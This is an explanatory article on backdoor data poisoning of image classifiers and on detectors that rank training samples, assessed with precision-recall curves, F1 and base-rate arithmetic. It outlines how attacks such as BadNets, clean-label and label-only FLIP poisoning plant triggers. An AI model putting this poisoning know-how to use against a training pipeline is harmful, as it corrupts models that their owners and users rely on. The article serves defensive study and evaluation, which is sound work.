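# Ranking training samples to find poisoned data, and scoring the result with precision-recall curves and average precision

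## What is a poisoned training set, and what does purifying it mean?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker alters some of the training examples, and the model learns a behaviour its owner did not want. One defence is to give every example a suspicion score, sort the examples by score and delete the highest-scoring ones. Researchers can evaluate the ranking with a precision-recall curve, or with average precision, which summarises the curve in a single number.

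The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines poisoning as any adversarial attack during the training stage, and dates the first known case to 2006. Some poisoning attacks only make a model worse overall, and a drop in the usual performance figures tends to reveal them. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. It is harder to notice because the model behaves normally otherwise.

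### The stop sign and the yellow square

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built the example that later papers keep returning to. Their model sorts photographs of US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some training photographs of stop signs, put a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the model on the originals and copies together. The model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without poisoned data. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

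The attack works because training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the examples it gets. Apart from the square, an altered photograph looks just like the genuine stop signs, which carry a different label. Only the square reliably predicts the wrong label, so the model can reduce its error most easily by learning to link the square to "speed limit". Ordinary photographs don't contain the square, so the link has no effect on an ordinary test set, and an owner who checks the model there sees little wrong.

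The yellow square is the trigger and "speed-limit sign" is the target class. Each altered copy is a poisoned sample, which is a training example that an attacker has altered, by changing its input, label or both, to change what the trained model does. Gu and colleagues imagined an attacker who runs the whole training process for a client. Researchers who work on cleaning datasets usually assume a weaker attacker, who can tamper with part of the data while the victim trains the model normally.

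### Image, label or both

The stop-sign attack changes both the image and the label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls this kind of attack dirty-label and treats it as the canonical kind. Its weakness is that anyone looking through the training set may find a stop sign labelled as a speed limit.

Clean-label attacks change an image but keep its correct label. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) first tried stamping the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class. This mostly failed. Even with 25% poisoning, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class, because the model could classify the images from their content without learning the trigger. Turner and colleagues then made the images harder to classify from their content before adding the trigger, either with small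 adversarial perturbations or by using a generative model to blend them slightly towards another class. The model then relied on the trigger, and the labels still looked right to a person.

An attacker can also leave every image alone and change only labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, study one such attack, called FLIP, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker first trains models on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data and records how their parameters change during training. An optimiser then searches for labels that would make a model trained only on the untouched images follow the same path. The attacker rounds the result to 1,500 outright label changes, 3% of the dataset. A model trained on these labels classified 99.7% of triggered images from the attacked class as the attacker's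 chosen class, although no training image contained the trigger. The attack lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images by about three percentage points.

These differences affect how well both detection methods and people can find poison. A method that looks for odd pixels will find nothing in FLIP, and a method that looks for wrong labels has little evidence to use in a clean-label attack. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), which sorts attacks into the same three kinds, found that people were good but not perfect at spotting poison with changed labels. When only the images had changed, people did about as well as random selection.

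### When a defender can act

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, group defences by what the defender has access to. A defender with an untrusted dataset can clean it before training, one who controls the training run can change the procedure to reduce the influence of poisoned samples, and one who receives a finished model can look for a backdoor and try to remove it. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, add that a defender can screen inputs to the deployed model. They favour cleaning the data, partly because earlier work showed that backdoors can persist through model repair and become active again.

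"Before training" here means before training the final model. Many detectors first train a model on the suspect data and look for traces of poison in its behavior on each sample. The defender can then discard that model and train the final one on the remaining data.

Data purification can mean removing poisoned samples from a training set. Hou and colleagues state the goal as finding all the poisoned samples while losing as few clean ones as possible. It can also mean selecting a subset believed to be clean, which may be quite small, and using it to train or repair a model or to calibrate another defence. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, alternate between using a partly poisoned extra dataset to weaken the backdoor in an infected model and using the improved model to find poisoned images in that dataset.

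The second job must be done with very few mistakes. Zeng and colleagues tested a repair method called I-BAU, which needs a clean set of 1,000 images. The trigger still worked on the repaired model 12.58% of the time when the set was truly clean, and 81.82% of the time when eight of the images were poisoned.

### Counting hits and misses

The poisoning rate is the share of the examined samples that are poisoned. If 500 of 5,000 training images are poisoned, the rate is 10%. Yuan and colleagues use 10% by default for attacks that change labels, which is on the high side. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) mostly use 1% or 5%, and go as low as 0.1%. The rate depends on which samples the defender examines. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so a clean-label attack that poisons 1% of the whole dataset poisons 10% of its target class.

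Suppose a detector flags 600 of the 5,000 images. Poisoned images are the positive class, the class the detector is supposed to find.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 (true positives) | 150 (false positives) | 600 |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 4,350 (true negatives) | 4,400 |
| Total | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged samples that are truly positive: 450 / 600, or 75%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of all positive samples that the detector flags: 450 / 500, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of negative samples that it wrongly flags: 150 / 4,500, or about 3.3%. (Detection accuracy, the share of all samples that the detector sorts correctly, is a fourth figure with problems of its own.)

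Precision and the false positive rate both depend on the 150 clean samples flagged by mistake, but precision compares them with all the flagged samples, while the false positive rate compares them with all the clean ones. When poison is rare, a detector can therefore have a low false positive rate and still have low precision. Yang and colleagues report recall and false positive rate for a range of detectors. One of them, PSBD, caught every poisoned image in a CIFAR-10 test with 1% poison, at a false positive rate of 11.31%. The test had 500 poisoned images and 49,500 clean ones, so PSBD wrongly flagged roughly 5,600 clean images, and its precision was about 8%. Yang and colleagues' own detector had a recall of 98.2% and a false positive rate of 1.02% in the same test, but about half of the images it flagged were clean.

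A defender who wants to remove the poison cares most about recall and can often accept losing some good images. Zeng and colleagues argue that precision matters most when picking out a clean subset, where the clean samples are the positive class. In the table above, 4,350 of the 4,400 unflagged images are clean, a precision of 98.9%, but a random hundred of them would still contain about one poisoned image on average. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that relies on a hundred clean CIFAR-10 images, and its recall fell from 99.95% to 3.11% when one of the hundred was poisoned.

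### Measuring the trained model

All the figures in the table describe the detector. The trained model has two measures of its own. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary, untriggered test inputs. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that it sends to the attacker's chosen label. Turner and colleagues write the second as

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

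where $f$ is the trained model, $T$ adds the trigger to an input $x$, and $y$ is the true label. The condition on the right leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway, since a correct answer on those would look like a successful attack. Dey and Islam count only images from the one class under attack, so figures from different papers do not always have the same denominator.

A defence cannot always reduce the attack success rate to zero. Dey and Islam trained a model on entirely clean labels and tested it on images containing the trigger. It classified 0.1% of trucks as "deer" but 6.1% of dogs as "cat", because models confuse dogs with cats even without an attack. A 6% success rate after a defence is therefore about as low as possible for the dog-to-cat attack, but for the truck-to-deer attack it means some of the poison's effect remains.

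Average accuracy on clean inputs can also hide a large drop in one class. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, while accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

Yang and colleagues removed samples from poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, retrained a model from scratch and averaged the results over attacks. When they removed the samples their detector had flagged, clean accuracy was 94.61% and attack success was 0.54%. When they removed the same number from each class at random, clean accuracy was 94.58% but attack success was 93.56%, so an owner looking only at clean accuracy could not have told the two models apart.

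Nobody can work out the attack success rate from the detector's table either. The detector in the running example misses 50 poisoned images, which make up 1.1% of the 4,400 images left after the defender deletes the 600 it flagged. Yang and colleagues chose attacks that succeed more than 80% of the time on an undefended model, and many of those attacks poison 1% of the data. A detector with 90% recall may therefore leave a working backdoor, but 50 images may also be too few, since 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images. The defender would have to train the model and try the trigger to find out.

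A real defender can't measure attack success, which requires the trigger, or precision and recall, which require a list of the poisoned samples. Experimenters have both the trigger and the list because they planted the poison themselves. A defender with an untrusted dataset and a few trustworthy test images can measure clean accuracy, but a backdoor attacker tries to leave that intact.

### Why detectors rank

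Yang and colleagues assume a defender who does not know the trigger, the type of attack, the target class, the poisoning rate, or whether the data is poisoned at all. This defender has no principled way to decide in advance that 600 is the right number of images to flag. Some methods still require such knowledge. SPECTRE, an established detector, uses the number of poisoned samples to set how many samples it removes, but Dey and Islam point out that no defender knows this number. Yang and colleagues had to supply both the number and the target class to include SPECTRE in their comparison.

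The scores rarely make clear how many samples to remove. One common score is the loss, which measures how badly a model fits an example. Models often learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones, so a low loss is suspicious. But *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that some clean samples have losses about as low as the poisoned ones, so no gap in the losses separates the two groups.

A detector that ranks samples only has to place poisoned ones above clean ones. The defender can then choose how many to delete or inspect, depending on how much time they have and how much data they can spare. *TraceGuard* (2026), a method for image-text data, converts its scores to percentiles, so a fixed setting selects the same fraction of any dataset regardless of the poisoning rate. However, ranking puts some samples at the top even when the dataset is clean, so a defender who always deletes the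 top 600 images would then delete 600 good ones.

Even a crude ranking can save a lot of work. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and ran it over 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned and mislabelled. Here a high loss was suspicious, because the classifier had not been trained on the poisoned images and its predictions conflicted with their wrong labels. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned ones. Precision (under 7%) and recall (20%) were both poor, but 300 images chosen at random would have included fewer than one poisoned image on average.

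## Why can accuracy look excellent while the poison stays in?

If a defender had deleted Turner and colleagues' 300 highest-loss images, about 80 of the 100 poisoned images would have stayed in the training set. Detection accuracy over all 50,000 images would still have been about 99.3%, almost entirely because the defender kept 49,620 clean images.

"Accuracy" can also mean the trained model's accuracy on clean inputs, which a backdoor barely lowers. Both kinds of accuracy can stay high even when the poison remains in the training data.

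### Flagging nothing

In the running example, 500 of 5,000 images are poisoned. A detector that flags nothing classifies the 4,500 clean images correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. Suppose another detector catches 450 of the 500 poisoned images and wrongly flags 450 of the 4,500 clean ones. It classifies 450 + 4,050 = 4,500 images correctly, so its accuracy is also 90%, although it finds nine-tenths of the poison.

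Accuracy becomes more misleading as poison gets rarer. With 500 poisoned images among 50,000, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate catches 475 poisoned images and wrongly flags 2,475 clean ones. Its accuracy is 95%, but its precision is about 16%. A detector that flags nothing has 99% accuracy, even though it leaves all 500 poisoned images in the dataset.

Compared with flagging nothing, a detector gains one correct decision for every poisoned image it flags and loses one for every clean image it flags, so its accuracy is higher only if more than half of the images it flags are poisoned. Tuning a detector for accuracy therefore means flagging only images that are more likely poisoned than not, and there may be very few of those. This is a bad rule for a defender willing to lose five clean images to remove one poisoned one.

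### From the false positive rate to precision

Let $\pi$ be the poisoning rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate. Out of $N$ samples, the detector flags $\pi R N$ poisoned ones and $(1-\pi)FN$ clean ones. Precision is the poisoned share of everything flagged, and $N$ cancels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Among the flagged samples, the ratio of poisoned to clean samples equals the ratio in the whole dataset multiplied by $R/F$, the recall divided by the false positive rate. For a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, $R/F$ is 19. If 10% of the dataset is poisoned, the ratio is 1:9 in the whole dataset and about 2:1 among the flagged samples. If 0.1% is poisoned, the ratios are 1:999 and about 1:53.

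The table assumes 95% recall throughout.

| Poisoning rate | Precision at a 5% false positive rate | Highest false positive rate for 50% precision | Highest false positive rate for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 10.6% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.96% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.095% | 0.011% |

In a dataset of 50,000 images with 0.1% poison, a detector that catches all 50 poisoned images can flag only about five clean ones if it is to reach 90% precision. Better recall barely raises precision. With 1% poison and a 5% false positive rate, for example, raising recall from 95% to 100% increases precision only from 16% to 17%.

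Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that detects intruders in computer systems. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the quality of the detector while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he calls precision the "Bayesian detection rate" and warns that the false alarm rate needed for high precision may be unattainable. University of British Columbia lecture slides on his work (2012) use an example with a million log records a day and one or two intrusions, each leaving ten records. With two intrusions, a detector that caught all 20 records at a false positive rate of 0.1% would also raise about a thousand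 false alarms, so its precision would be about 2%.

The analogy with poisoning is imperfect because someone has to investigate an intrusion alarm, whereas a defender can delete a suspicious image without looking at it. When flagged images are simply deleted, the false positive rate is the share of clean images lost, so a defender who can spare 5% of them can accept a 5% false positive rate at any poisoning rate. The limits in the table matter when a person has to inspect the flagged images, or when a flag might lead to an accusation against whoever supplied the data.

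### What balanced accuracy and F1 repair

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean samples left alone, or $(R + 1 - F)/2$. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. True negatives do not appear, so having many unflagged clean images cannot raise the score. The second form gives an F1 of zero when nothing is flagged.

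| Detector | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 poisoned in 5,000: flags nothing | 90% | 50% | undefined | 0% |
| 500 poisoned in 5,000: flags 450 poisoned, 450 clean | 90% | 90% | 50% | 64% |
| 500 poisoned in 50,000: flags nothing | 99% | 50% | undefined | 0% |
| 500 poisoned in 50,000: flags 475 poisoned, 2,475 clean | 95% | 95% | 16% | 28% |

Both measures give a poor score to a detector that flags nothing. But balanced accuracy depends only on recall and the false positive rate, so it doesn't reflect how rare poisoned images are. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a balanced accuracy of 95% at every poisoning rate. When 0.1% of the images are poisoned, 98% of the images it flags are clean.

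F1 is sensitive to rare poison, but it weights precision and recall equally, which defenders usually don't. Suppose one detector flags 250 of the 500 poisoned images and no clean ones, while another flags all 500 plus 500 clean ones. Both have an F1 of 67%. After deletion, the first leaves 250 poisoned images in the training set. The second leaves none but also removes 11% of the clean images, a loss most people worried about a backdoor would consider worthwhile.

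F1 also depends on the choice of positive class. If clean images are the positive class, a detector that calls all 5,000 images clean has 90% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 95%. An F1 score is hard to interpret without knowing the positive class and the poisoning rate. It also describes only one cutoff in the ranking, and another could give a very different score.

### What two recent detectors report

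Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten common pitfalls in every one. One of the ten is using unsuitable performance measures. They consider accuracy alone insufficient for a detection system because it does not show true and false positives separately, and they add that even these can hide poor precision when attacks are rare. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the list of pitfalls before designing an experiment, and names base-rate neglect among them.

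*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data. It then adds random noise to each image and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. Triggers are built to work reliably, so predictions for poisoned images should change less. Lin and colleagues also measure this change for 100 images known to be clean, set the threshold so that about 5% of clean images should fall at or below it, and flag every training image at or below it.

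In their abstract, Lin and colleagues claim higher "detection accuracy" than earlier defences, but they report recall and false positive rate in their comparisons. Where they state the poisoning rate, it is often 0.3%. At that rate, a detector that flags 5% of clean images has a precision of under 6% even if it catches all the poison.

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, which Gao, Peng and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025, describes Telltale, a detector that uses each training sample's loss over time. Telltale discards the losses recorded before the model settles, compresses the rest and converts them into frequencies with a Fourier transform. A clustering algorithm then separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones, without needing a trusted clean dataset. Telltale's "detection accuracy" is 95.52% or more, according to the abstract. Gao and colleagues define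 this as the rate at which Telltale correctly identifies poisoned samples, which is recall. A detector that flagged nothing would therefore score zero.

The formula above converts both sets of results into precision and ordinary detection accuracy.

| Detector and test | Poisoning rate | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
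| RPP, CIFAR-10, target is a small class | 0.3% | 99.4% | 7.3% | 3.9% | 92.7% | 99.7% |
| RPP, CIFAR-10, target is a mid-sized class | 0.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% | 16.6% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| RPP, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3% | 100% | 20.1% | 1.5% | 80.0% | 99.7% |
| RPP, CIFAR-10, weakened trigger | 10% | 99.7% | 15.9% | 41.1% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| Telltale, WaNet attack | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% | 95.9% | 99.7% | 95.0% |
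| Telltale, ISSBA attack | 1% | 97.20% | 0.23% | 81.1% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Telltale, Narcissus attack | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% | 7.3% | 99.4% | 99.95% |

The WaNet and ISSBA tests nearly isolate the base-rate effect. Telltale's recall and false positive rate are almost identical in the two, but its precision is 96% with 5% poison and 81% with 1%. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, needs to poison only 25 of the 50,000 images. Telltale caught 24 of them and wrongly flagged about 305 clean images, or 0.6% of the clean ones. Flagging nothing would have given slightly higher accuracy but left all 25 poisoned images in the data.

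RPP can still be useful for deletion despite its low precision. In the mid-sized-class test, it caught nearly all the poison and flagged only 1.5% of the clean images. Deletion would remove a larger share of the clean images on MNIST, where RPP would flag about 1,200 clean images in a set of 6,000 to find 18 poisoned ones.

*RPP* emphasizes "imbalanced" data, which refers to differences in size between image classes, not to the proportion of poisoned samples. Lin and colleagues measure imbalance by dividing the size of the largest class by the size of the smallest, so a value of 1 means that all the classes are equally large. With 0.3% poison, a dataset with a value of 1 still has about 332 clean images for every poisoned one.

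Class imbalance causes its own problems, which accuracy would hide. Lin and colleagues tested an older detector, activation clustering, against Narcissus on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 200 times the size of its smallest. It flagged 0.0% of the poisoned images and 0.0% of the clean ones, to one decimal place. RPP caught 56.7% of the poisoned images at a false positive rate of 23.2%. If the poisoning rate were 1% or lower, activation clustering would have an accuracy of at least 99% and RPP about 77%. Lin and colleagues also warn that RPP's false positives may fall unevenly across classes if the trusted clean images are unrepresentative. The overall false positive rate could then hide heavy losses in a class that already had few images.

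The figures in Telltale's abstract are slightly too favorable. It states that recall was never below 95.52% and the false positive rate never above 0.61%, but Gao and colleagues also report a recall of 94.65% on recordings of spoken digits and 95.44% on a set of short texts, and a false positive rate of 0.75% on a large image dataset.

Gao and colleagues report a higher false positive rate for Telltale, 1.24%, on CIFAR-10 with no poison in it. They rightly insist on this test, since most real datasets are probably clean. At that rate, Telltale would flag about 620 of the 50,000 images. ASSET, an earlier detector with a false positive rate of 37%, would flag about 18,500. On a clean dataset, precision is zero for any detector that flags something, and recall is undefined because there are no poisoned images to find.

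Gao and colleagues also examined Telltale's mistakes. Telltale missed 67 poisoned images in the WaNet test, and the backdoored model did not assign 40 of them to the attacker's class. The researchers take this as confirmation that the missed images have no backdoor effect, but the model did assign the other 27 to that class. Of the 104 clean images that Telltale wrongly flagged, the model misclassified 61, so many may have been odd or confusing examples.

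### The trained model's accuracy

Clean accuracy is even less informative about poison. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) trained models on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, using five attacks. Before any defence, clean accuracy was between 94.15% and 94.81%, and attack success was between 98.96% and 100%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, clean accuracy was 61% to 64%, but the attacks still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

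The amount of poison hardly affects clean accuracy. When Gao and colleagues raised the poisoning rate of a simple patch attack from 0.5% to 5%, clean accuracy fell from 93.21% to 93.04%. With 10,000 test images, as in CIFAR-10, chance alone can shift a measured accuracy of 93% by about half a percentage point in either direction. A defender could not detect a difference of 0.17 points, and would not have an unpoisoned model for comparison.

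Clean accuracy also does not reliably change when a defence removes the backdoor. Mu and colleagues' undefended WaNet model had a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an attack success rate of 99.50%. Their method, which repairs the model using clean images, cut the attack success rate to 0.46%, while clean accuracy barely changed, at 94.32%. Fine-pruning, an older method that removes neurons thought to serve the backdoor, lowered clean accuracy to 89.86%, but the attack still succeeded 99.36% of the time.

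Clean accuracy is still worth measuring after purification, because it shows how much the defence has reduced performance on clean data. But a defender shouldn't use it to choose the safer model, because a model with a fully working backdoor can score higher than the purified one. Mu and colleagues tested their method against a patch attack on a traffic-sign dataset, without using any trusted clean images. Attack success fell from 100% to 12.31%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 99.02% to 90.13%.

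## How does a detector turn a training set into a ranked list?

The hard part of ranking training samples is finding a measurable property that differs between poisoned and clean samples without knowing which are which. Each score therefore depends on an assumption about how poisoned samples behave, and an attacker can often make that assumption false.

### Comparing an infected model with a repaired one

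A model with a backdoor and one without it give different predictions for triggered images but similar predictions for ordinary ones. A defender with both models could rank the training images by how much the two predictions differ, but a defender with only poisoned data has no backdoor-free model.

Mu and colleagues build an approximate one. Their repair method, Progressive Backdoor Erasing, uses adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make a model misclassify them. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they search for the change $r$ that raises the model's loss the most:

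$$\max_{r} L(x + r, y; \theta') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert r \rVert_p < \varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta'$ denotes the infected model's parameters, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. The change can make the model predict any wrong class. In a clean ten-class model, the wrong predictions spread about evenly, so each of the other nine classes gets roughly 11% of them. In infected models, at least 40% of the wrong predictions went to the attacker's class.

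Mu and colleagues suspect that the search tends to activate the same neurons as the trigger. The distance between the features of adversarial examples and those of triggered images was 15.9 for a model infected with the WaNet attack, and 48.1 when they made the adversarial examples from a clean model. They also prove that a substantial part of $r$ points along the trigger if the classifier is linear and the trigger is simply added to the image. For deep networks, they have only experimental evidence.

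Adversarial examples can therefore stand in for the triggered images that the defender cannot identify. The method runs as a loop:

1. Draw a random sample of the training data, poison included, as the "extra dataset".
2. Make an adversarial example from each of its images, keep the image's label, and fine-tune the infected model on the results. Most of these labels are not the attacker's class, so this weakens the link between trigger and target.
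3. Fine-tune again on the unaltered images in the extra dataset, to recover the clean accuracy lost in step 2.
4. Run every training image through both the original infected model and the repaired one, and rank the images by how similar the two outputs are.
5. Use the top-ranked images as the new extra dataset and return to step 2.

The score in step 4 is the cosine similarity of the two models' logits, the raw class scores that a model turns into probabilities:

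$$S(x) = \frac{\langle a(x;\theta'),\, a(x;\theta^t)\rangle}{\lVert a(x;\theta')\rVert\,\lVert a(x;\theta^t)\rVert}$$

where $a(x;\theta')$ are the infected model's logits and $a(x;\theta^t)$ the repaired model's. Take an invented model with logits for stop signs, speed limits and warnings, in that order. Given a stop sign with the yellow square, the infected model might output (2, 9, 1) and the repaired one (8, 1, 2), so $S$ is 0.35. For an ordinary stop sign the outputs might be (8, 1, 2) and (7, 2, 2), and $S$ is 0.99.

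High similarity suggests a clean image, so a suspicion score would be $-S$. Mu and colleagues put clean images at the top and treat the task explicitly as ranking, which lets them use precision-recall curves and average precision. (In their example, average precision rises from 0.25 to 0.93 over the iterations.)

The repaired model is still poor in the early rounds, so they keep only the top 10% or 20% of the training data as clean. Later they keep 70%. With 10% poison, that larger set is entirely clean if every poisoned image ranks in the bottom 30%.

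The ranking and the repair depend on each other. If a few poisoned images stay near the top of the ranking, they go back into the extra dataset with the attacker's label. Mu and colleagues say this is why their method left an attack success rate of 11.3% against the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, since a visible patch needs only a few images to work. Clean-label poison is difficult for a different reason. Its real class is the target class, so both models may predict the same class, and any difference has to come from the rest of the logits.

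A defender can also make the comparison with one model and two versions of the image. Lin and colleagues' RPP does this by adding noise. STRIP, an older detector, perturbs each image and measures the entropy of the predictions, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over the classes. Low entropy is suspicious because a robust trigger still produces the same prediction after the image is perturbed. When Yuan and colleagues tested STRIP on CIFAR-10, it caught 99% of the poisoned images from SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern, at a false positive rate of about 10%. It caught about 1% of those from WaNet and the Input-Aware attack, which both adapt the trigger to each image. Yuan and colleagues think that perturbing these images scatters the predictions just as it does for clean ones.

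### What Progressive Unified Defense adds

Niu and colleagues extended the loop into Progressive Unified Defense. It needs only a small, partly poisoned extra dataset, which they built by sampling 10% of the training data.

They keep the cosine score but compare the infected model with an average of the repaired models instead of the latest one. After each round they update this "teacher" model:

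$$\eta^{t+1} = \alpha\,\eta^{t} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta^{t+1}$$

where $\eta$ is the teacher's parameters and $\theta^{t+1}$ the newly repaired model's. They set $\alpha$ to 0.99 at first, so that the weak early models drop out of the average fairly quickly, and to 0.999 later. One bad round then has little effect on the ranking.

They also run SPECTRE, a detector that searches for outliers in a model's features, before the loop starts and after each ranking. Against three attacks that each used 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the two methods together caught nearly all of the poisoned images.

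| Attack | Cosine score alone | SPECTRE alone | Progressive Unified Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 455 | 488 | 499 |
| Blend | 483 | 492 | 500 |
| SIG | 473 | 489 | 500 |

These counts give recall but not the number of clean images each method flagged. SPECTRE looks better than the cosine score here, but Niu and colleagues found that it gets much worse when the number of poisoned images rises from 500 to 5,000. They therefore use the cosine ranking to remove most of the poison, then apply SPECTRE to what is left.

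Niu and colleagues also use the flagged images for a form of machine unlearning. They fine-tune the model to *increase* its loss on these images, with a penalty for moving parameters too far from their infected values. This makes false positives more harmful, since the model would also unlearn clean images flagged by mistake.

Niu and colleagues put the least consistent images first when filtering, so poisoned images are at the top. For their precision-recall curves, they put the most consistent images first, so clean images are at the top. The two orders generally give different average precision, even though the scores are the same.

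### Directions and clusters in the features

A model trained on poisoned data may already separate poisoned images from clean ones in its features, the numbers that one of its later layers computes for each image. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argued in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training amplifies the features that respond to the trigger, because the trigger alone strongly predicts the label.

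Their method takes one label at a time. Let $R(x_i)$ be the features of the $i$-th image with that label and $\bar R$ the average over all of them. A singular value decomposition finds $v$, the direction in which the features vary most around their average. The suspicion score is the squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

This works only if $v$ points from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the images with this label is poisoned, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average features of the two groups. Mixing the groups adds variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along $\Delta$. That has to stand out against the ordinary variation inside each group. If the variance inside each group is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, Tran and colleagues show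 that the following is sufficient:

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Some cut along $v$ then misses less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images and wrongly flags less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean ones. This guarantees a precision of just over 50%, because clean images outnumber poisoned ones by $(1-\varepsilon)$ to $\varepsilon$. The condition gets harder to meet as poison gets rarer. The group averages must be about 7.7$\sigma$ apart with 10% poison and about 24.5$\sigma$ apart with 1%. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant 6, so smaller gaps may be enough in practice.

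In one of their tests, the poison was photographs of planes with one changed pixel, labelled as birds. Adding it to the real birds raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. The method failed on raw pixels, and measuring the length of each feature vector left a lot of overlap between clean and poisoned images. Researchers still use the score. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies the same procedure to models of program code.

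An attack can keep poisoned and clean samples close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images whose features barely differed from those of the target class. The detector was even given the identity of the poisoned class. It flagged 135 images per test, and for most class pairs it found none of the 100 poisoned ones. Picking 135 images at random would have found around 15, so the detector must have ranked the poisoned images as less suspicious than ordinary ones.

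Activation clustering starts from similar features but produces groups instead of scores. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) takes the activations of the last hidden layer, separates them by class and compresses them with independent component analysis. It then splits each class in two with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. This should separate poisoned samples from clean ones because the model recognises a real speed-limit sign by the sign's own features, but a poisoned stop sign in the same class by the features of a stop sign plus the trigger.

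K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so Chen and colleagues need a rule to decide whether one of them is poison. The rule that takes the least compute compares cluster sizes. In their experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, while poison formed a smaller cluster. Another rule uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, and treats the smaller cluster as poison if the fit is good. The rule that takes the most compute retrains the model without a cluster and checks whether the new model assigns the removed images their training label or another class. To get a ranked list, a defender would have to add a score, such as how much closer each image is to the suspected cluster's centre than to the other centre.

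*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) warns that features do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10. But Tran and colleagues got a clear separation with single-pixel triggers, so the result probably depends on the model and the details of the attack.

### When half the class is poison

When Yuan and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, recall averaged over twelve attacks was only 6.6% for activation clustering and 10.7% for spectral signatures. Much of the poor performance comes from the poisoning rate. Attacks that changed labels poisoned 10% of the dataset, or 5,000 images, and most of these attacks gave every poisoned image the same label. About half the images with that label were then poisoned, so the poison was no longer a small group of outliers.

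This is close to the worst case for activation clustering, because Chen and colleagues' size rule treats two clusters of equal size as a sign that the class is clean. In several tests the method flagged nothing. When Yuan and colleagues instead spread the poison over five target classes, its average recall was 86.9%.

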